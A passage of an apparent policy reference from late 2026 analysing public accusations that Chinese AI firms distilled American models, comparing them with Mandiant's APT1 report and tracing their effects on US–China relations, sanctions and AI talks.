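The chip argument also has a weakness, which is that collecting and imitating a model's responses takes few chips. If the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February averaged 2,000 tokens each, a figure invented for illustration, they would make 32 billion tokens of training data. DeepSeek reported using 14.8 trillion tokens in the first phase of training V3, so one pass through the exchanges would take about 0.2 percent as much computing as that phase. If each exchange were ten times as long,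 it would take about 2 percent. Reinforcement learning would add more, but most of the computing goes into building a student model good enough to benefit from the responses.

Chip controls could still limit distillation by holding back those student models. Distillation also weakens the controls by letting a developer get more out of the chips it has. FDD emphasised this second effect by describing distillation as a way around the controls, and *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the policy institute IAPS, calls for policy that directly addresses the link with chips. Both effects are plausible, but their size depends on how much distillation improves a model, which Anthropic has not shown. Anthropic would have lost nothing by publishing its findings in February and making the case for chip controls elsewhere. It left the chip argument out of its September account of distillation.

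### Older practice in cybersecurity

Security companies have been publicly accusing foreign organisations for more than a decade. The best-known example is *APT1*, a February 2013 report in which the American company Mandiant accused Unit 61398 of the Chinese army of stealing data from at least 141 organisations since 2006.

Mandiant published more than 3,000 indicators, including domain names and malware fingerprints, so that other organisations could search their own networks. It reported that in over 97 percent of 1,905 connections, the intruders had used IP addresses registered in Shanghai and computers set to simplified Chinese. It described the unit's building in the city and traced several operators through their online names. It also admitted that publishing would reduce its ability to watch the group.

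China denied the accusation, and some analysts objected that Mandiant had not properly tested other explanations. Mandiant had considered one alternative, that another large, secret Chinese-speaking group was doing the same work right outside the unit's gates. In May 2014, American prosecutors indicted five officers of Unit 61398. The indictment meant that investigators with legal powers had examined the matter and made their own public accusation, though it was not a conviction.

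Some of this also applies to distillation. Anthropic could publish the domains of proxy services, or say what proportion of a campaign's requests contained staff details. It could also list the innocent explanations it considered and say why it rejected them. Payment cards and home internet addresses are different because many belong to people whose details the operators stole or borrowed.

Outsiders could verify less with Anthropic's indicators than with Mandiant's. The 141 victims in Mandiant's report each had their own logs, so many organisations could test parts of the accusation separately. The evidence of a campaign against Claude is mostly on Anthropic's own systems. Mandiant gained publicity and customers from its report, but it was not a competitor of the Chinese army. Anthropic is the victim, the investigator and a commercial rival of the accused, so its findings need an outside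 check more.

In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that accusations of wrongful acts by states "should be substantiated". The group added that tracing an activity to a country's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that country's government. The agreement is not legally binding and does not specify whether accusers must make their evidence public. The United States and Britain maintain that international law does not require this.

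The agreement applies most closely to the agencies' statement that the Chinese government likely knew about the campaigns, though imperfectly, because knowing about a company's conduct is different from organising it. The agreement does not apply to Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba, since both are companies, but the reasoning behind it does. An address or customer in China is not enough to identify the company responsible, and whoever makes a serious accusation should be ready to support it.

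### A possible test for naming

The following test is this reference's own synthesis. Before naming a company, an accuser would answer four questions:

1. Which claim does the evidence prove? Running false accounts, buying transcripts and training a model are separate claims, and the accuser should make only those it can support.
2. How confident is it? A probability range for each claim would be better than "high confidence" for a whole campaign.
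3. Who else has checked? A partner counts only if it reached the conclusion from its own records. An outside reviewer could examine the logs under a confidentiality agreement and publish a short opinion, which would protect the detection methods.
4. What can readers do with the name that they could not do with the warning alone?

The accuser should also give the company a few days to reply. Journalists sometimes avoid this because a source might come under pressure or a document might disappear. A developer that has already banned the accounts runs less risk, because the logs are on its own systems and the ban has alerted the operator.

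| Case | Claim with the best support | Outside check so far | What the name adds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's relayed requests | It sent customers' questions to Claude | None published | Customers learn where their data went | Name it, after an outside check |
| MiniMax's proxy service | It owns the service; the purpose is an inference | None published | Users can leave, and outsiders can check the ownership | Name the shell company too |
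| SenseTime | It bought transcripts | None published | Some information about who buys them | Name it only as a buyer, once someone has checked |
| StepFun | Unclear | None published | Little, without evidence | Wait |
| The biology platform | It evaded regional limits and safeguards | Authorities informed | Little for the public, with a risk to scientists | Tell officials privately |
| xAI | It used some of OpenAI's outputs in training | Musk's sworn testimony | Shows that American companies do it too | Name it |

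Moonshot's case would be unusually easy to check, because its customers have their own copies of the conversations. A customer could give a reviewer a question they typed into Kimi, the answer, and the time. If Anthropic's logs contained the same question and the same long answer at that time, coincidence would be practically impossible, so the match would prove that the request reached Claude. Anthropic would not have to reveal how it found the accounts. A few dozen matches from unrelated customers would make it very hard to blame anyone but Moonshot, though they would not show that Moonshot trained on the answers.

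The xAI case tests whether accusers are consistent. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that OpenAI publicly mentioned Musk's admission when it withdrew its models from Cursor, a coding tool. The admission does not show that xAI used false accounts or worked on a similar scale, so an accuser should not describe it as the same conduct. But Musk made it under oath as head of the company, which makes it better evidence of training on a rival's outputs than anything published about the six companies in the advisory.

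The allegation against StepFun is the weakest under the test. The agencies gave no confidence level and cited no records, and Anthropic did not name the company in either of its public reports. The agencies may well have good evidence. If so, they could state how confident they are and let a developer whose models StepFun allegedly used confirm the requests from its own logs.

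## How public accusations affect relations between the United States and China

A complaint about false accounts begins as a matter between a company and its customers. In Moonshot's case, it took about five months to become a dispute between governments:

- By late February 2026, Anthropic had privately traced a campaign to Moonshot. It has not disclosed when.
- On 23 February, Anthropic published the accusation.
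- On 23 April, the White House endorsed the general charge against Chinese companies, though its memo named none.
- On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of foreign companies that stole from American ones, "we have the ability to sanction them".
- On 22 July, Kratsios named Moonshot in a post on X.
- On 27 July, China's Commerce Ministry told Washington to stop its "smearing and sanction threats" and promised to take necessary measures, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Criticizes US 'Smearing, Sanction Threats' Against Chinese AI Firms* (2026).

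The ministry's warning came five days after Kratsios's post but more than five months after Anthropic's. Beijing therefore seems to have reacted mainly to the American government, which, unlike Anthropic, can impose sanctions.

American officials also broadened the accusation when they repeated it. The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* reports that Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable to develop Kimi K3. He also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and used more of them in Thailand, implying that it had evaded export controls. Bessent said officials were finding watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones, but neither he nor Kratsios showed the evidence.

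*White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that some industry experts doubted that Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities. Fable 5 had been available for only about five weeks when Moonshot unveiled K3. Moonshot told Chinese media that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, not from distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

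### What China's government says

China's Commerce Ministry gave its fullest response on 9 September, the day after the joint advisory. In the National Law Review's translation, a spokesperson called the accusation of "industrial-scale" distillation baseless and without legal basis. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that AI model companies everywhere use, and said it makes learning more efficient and helps developing countries share in the benefits of AI.

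The spokesperson then accused the United States of a double standard, saying that American companies' own reports show they extensively distil the models China shares openly. The ministry also said Washington had used state power for private firms by having security agencies issue the advisory, which tied the interests of individual companies to national security and interfered in normal business. It complained that American AI companies put broad geographical restrictions and other unfair terms in their user agreements, which the advisory seemed to endorse. Finally, it accused Washington of trying to keep a monopoly on computing power and data so that only the United States would benefit.

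The statement ended by saying that the two presidents had already agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, and that China was willing to take part on the basis of equality and mutual benefit. But it warned that China would "resolutely take countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies. The ministry did not specify the countermeasures. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a shorter official version in English, leaves out the complaint about user agreements but keeps the warning.

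In a briefer reply, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told Washington to stop making unfounded accusations and smears, and said China's AI development came from technological self-reliance and strength. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) notes that Mao's reply did not address the allegations about individual companies or the account of how they routed requests and shared subscriptions.

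The two ministries' answers are hard to reconcile, because the Commerce Ministry described models learning from one another across borders while Mao credited self-reliance. The Commerce Ministry called the accusation baseless but spent most of its statement defending the technique, and it never mentioned false accounts, which are central to Anthropic's complaint. However, the agencies had published no evidence for it to rebut, as Chen and Li (2026) objected in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the state-run *Global Times*.

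The ministry is right that no American statute forbids distillation by name, but that does not excuse an operator who pays with stolen cards. Its complaint about state power also has some merit, because the agencies relied partly on breaches of private contracts. However, governments often warn businesses about fraud, and the advisory imposed no penalties.

### The talks in Chengdu

American and Chinese officials had discussed the matter more practically at private meetings in Chengdu in July. US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators that some collection of American models' outputs could amount to intellectual-property theft. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where the conduct amounted to such theft, The Standard reported. They made no concrete commitments.

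That account of the Chinese response comes from one US official. Neither the Commerce Department nor China's Cyberspace Administration answered Reuters's questions about it.

The offer may also be narrower than it sounds. Intellectual-property claims to a model's ordinary outputs are weak even under American law, so Chinese officials could reasonably say that few campaigns qualify. Paying with stolen cards is fraud, which the reported offer did not cover. American officials might have more success asking the Chinese police to pursue one well-documented case of card theft.

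Still, Chinese officials went further in Chengdu than either ministry did in September. Regulators can discipline a company more easily when they do not appear to be following American orders.

### American penalties and the reasons for them

American officials have threatened to punish distillation, but the penalties they have imposed concern chips and other thefts. The table summarizes the situation in early December 2026, as far as public reports show.

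| Measure | Status | Is distillation the stated reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Cleared a House committee in April; not law | Yes |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Introduced in October; in committee | In part, but it offers only voluntary standards |
| Trade blacklisting of distillers | Threatened in July; no known listing | Yes |
| Trade blacklisting of DeepSeek | Approved in 2025, then held back | No, national-security risk |
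| Sanctions on five companies linked to a former Google engineer | Imposed on 19 October | No, trade-secret theft |
| Licences for overseas computing | In force since 19 November | No, access to chips |
| Trade blacklisting of seven companies in Southeast Asia | Announced on 23 November | No, diversion of chips |
| Three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment | Approved on 3 December for the annual defence bill; not yet law | No, access to chips and equipment |

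The first bill, Representative Huizenga's, is the main attempt to penalise distillation itself. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April by 43 votes to none, according to The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that carrying it out would cost $35 million through 2031. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to pass it. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

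FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, urged Congress in June to enact the distillation bill along with four others on chips, chipmaking equipment and computing. Three of the five have since been added to the defence package, but the distillation bill has not, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

The second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would give NIST 180 days to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards against them. The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsors list China among five countries of concern.

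The US government can blacklist a company for distillation without a new law. The Commerce Department's Entity List bars American companies from supplying a listed company without a licence, which officials will probably refuse. But *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) found that, as of mid-October, the government had not listed any company over distillation.

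Relations with China were one reason the United States held off blacklisting DeepSeek. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026) reported in June that a government committee had approved DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies for the blacklist in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had avoided listing Chinese companies for fear of escalating tensions. China can harm American defence, car and chip companies if it retaliates, because it dominates the supply of rare earth minerals they need.

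The chip measures are much further along. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires certain data centres outside the United States to have a licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Some existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, VOA reports. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

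The stated reasons for the US blacklisting of seven companies in November may not be the only ones. Kratsios had accused Moonshot of both distillation and getting restricted chips in the same series of claims. The blacklisted companies included Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore-based unit of Alibaba. According to Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, the Commerce Department cited a risk that the seven companies would divert advanced chips. The department gave no details of any violation by Apex. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*.

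The United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022, long before anyone accused DeepSeek of distillation. There is no public evidence that any official used the chip rules to respond to Alibaba's use of Claude, although an official who was angry about it might have found them convenient.

### Whether publicity has damaged relations

Talks continued alongside the threats. This suggests that public accusations did not seriously damage relations, since serious damage should have led to cancelled meetings, stalled talks or Chinese penalties.

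| Month in 2026 | Accusations, threats and penalties | Talks and agreements |
|---|---|---|
| April | White House memo; distillation bill clears committee | None reported |
| May | None reported | Officials explore an emergency channel for AI before Trump's visit to China |
| July | Bessent threatens sanctions; Kratsios names Moonshot; China promises measures | Commerce officials meet in Chengdu |
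| September | Joint advisory; China threatens countermeasures | Presidents agree on an AI dialogue and an incident channel |
| October | Sanctions over trade-secret theft; China promises measures | None reported |
| November | New rule on overseas computing; blacklisting of an Alibaba unit | Presidents meet in Shenzhen |

Axios thought the White House's April memo could complicate Trump's trip to Beijing the following month, but the trip went ahead. The Washington summit ended on 25 September, 17 days after the joint advisory, with an agreement to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported that both sides presented the summit as having eased tensions. China had threatened countermeasures two weeks earlier, but it appears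 to have taken none over distillation by early December.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). In China's account, AI should stay "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026).

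The September agreement is a weaker test of the advisory's effect on relations than it looks. The Commerce Ministry's statement of 9 September already mentioned the presidents' decision to hold an AI dialogue, so the decision came before the summit and probably before the advisory. The agreement shows only that the advisory did not reverse that decision.

Both governments also had strong reasons to keep talking, whatever American companies published. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) attributes the revived interest in an emergency channel to shared alarm about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. At the September summit, the two countries agreed on better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction, which neither was likely to give up over a dispute about chatbot accounts.

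China's threats are not a good measure of damage to relations either, because its Commerce Ministry seems to promise "necessary measures" whenever Washington imposes or threatens sanctions. It did so again, without specifying the measures, when the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies in October over trade secrets taken from Google, according to *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026).

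Relations with China also affected U.S. policy, since Kessler held back listings to avoid a quarrel. Some officials may have published accusations because they did not want to impose penalties. If so, keeping the accusations private might have led to harsher action and made relations worse.

The talks went ahead despite the publicity, and Chinese warnings quickly followed official accusations. It is unclear whether the two presidents would have agreed on more without the dispute. Finding out would require comparing campaigns that the accusers publicised with similar ones they did not, but there are only a few episodes, all in the same year as a war in Iran, tariff negotiations and new chip controls.

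Public accusations might harm relations in ways that summit statements don't show. At the first US–China talks on AI, in Switzerland in 2024, American officials wanted to discuss the danger of losing control of AI. The Chinese delegation dismissed that concern as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a technology as "a trap". When the NSA accuses China's leading AI companies just before a new dialogue, it gives Chinese negotiators another reason to think so.

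Chen and Li quoted Chinese experts who warned that mistrust could damage AI safety testing. As an example, the article cited a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had declined to give Britain's AI Security Institute its latest model before release. That case involved no Chinese company, so it is weak evidence that accusations of distillation have harmed safety work.

### Military users in the rerouted requests

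Anthropic's September report could cause a different kind of trouble because it described Chengdu surveillance data that a likely Chinese military user entered into Kimi, and Russian government credentials that a DeepSeek user exposed.

Chinese officials who read this would learn that material from a possible military user had reached an American company that shares intelligence with US authorities. Moonshot's own systems sent Anthropic the data, so no hacking was involved. But China's security services might still treat the result as foreign spying, and could respond by restricting American companies that have nothing to do with distillation. Russia also now has a reason to take an interest, although it had no part in the dispute.

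The disclosure might also stop the practice faster than American sanctions would. Moonshot and DeepSeek may have to explain to their own government why sensitive data went to the United States, and they probably fear that more than legal action by Anthropic. The employees responsible could face much more serious penalties than losing access to their accounts.

Anthropic could have reduced these risks by sharing some details only in private briefings, such as the city where the cameras were and which Russian ministry had links to the exposed data. Kimi's customers needed to know only that Moonshot had sent their conversations elsewhere and that some of those conversations contained sensitive government data.

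### Ways to limit escalation

The easiest improvement would be to separate accusations against companies from accusations against governments. The joint advisory combined the two by adding, without evidence, that the Chinese government likely knew about the campaigns. Liu Wei, a researcher in Beijing quoted by Chen and Li, accused Washington of forcibly linking companies' activities to the Chinese government and military. If the Americans accuse only Moonshot, Chinese regulators can investigate the company without admitting complicity. If the agencies have good evidence of government involvement, they could present it separately.

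American officials could test the offer Chinese regulators made in Chengdu by privately giving them one documented case before publishing it. Once the developer had banned the accounts, officials could share the case and allow, say, 30 days for a response. Reuters does not give the date of the July talks, so Kratsios may have named Moonshot before or after them. If he named it afterwards, Chinese officials had at most three weeks to act.

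If a developer notifies regulators privately, the regulators might simply warn the company, which could then destroy records that an outside investigator would want. Customers would also wait longer to learn that a company had passed on their data. Private notice therefore suits cases in which only the developer has lost something, such as the use of Claude to clean a dataset, better than cases like Moonshot's.

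Neutral review would help most before the government imposes a penalty. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes concerns that the distillation bill's public list of offenders could be based on AI companies' own disclosures, without independent checks. It also reports proposals to publish a summary of the evidence against each company and to limit the offence to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. That definition would exclude companies that had only broken terms of use.

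Even if Beijing rejected an American reviewer's findings, other governments and American courts could find them useful. Global Times reported that in late October a federal judge ruled for Alibaba in its challenge to the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies and blocked some of the restrictions. Officials who expect a lawsuit therefore have a reason to get the evidence checked first.

The new incident channel seems poorly suited to ordinary distillation complaints. VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* reports that neither government has explained what counts as an AI incident, how the channel will work or which agencies will use it. Bessent had proposed it amid worries about cyberattacks, biological misuse, malfunctioning autonomous systems and threats to critical infrastructure. If officials fill it with complaints about false accounts, their counterparts may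 be slower to answer an urgent message. Commercial complaints could instead go to the commerce officials who met in Chengdu or through the AI dialogue.

The channel could be useful if a developer found that a relayed request had exposed working credentials for a Chinese power grid or hospital. A quick private warning would protect people in China and might build some trust. This would require American officials to promise not to exploit the credentials first and Chinese officials to believe that promise.

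Better technical defences could also reduce the need for accusations. A developer can change what its API returns without naming anyone, which gives Beijing much less to retaliate against than a public list of offenders. One person familiar with Zhipu's plans told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had helped to delay its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, according to The Business Times. A single anonymous source is weak evidence of how well the safeguards work. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that such safeguards are likely to affect some Chinese developers sooner than limits on overseas computing, because the safeguards interfere with post-training.
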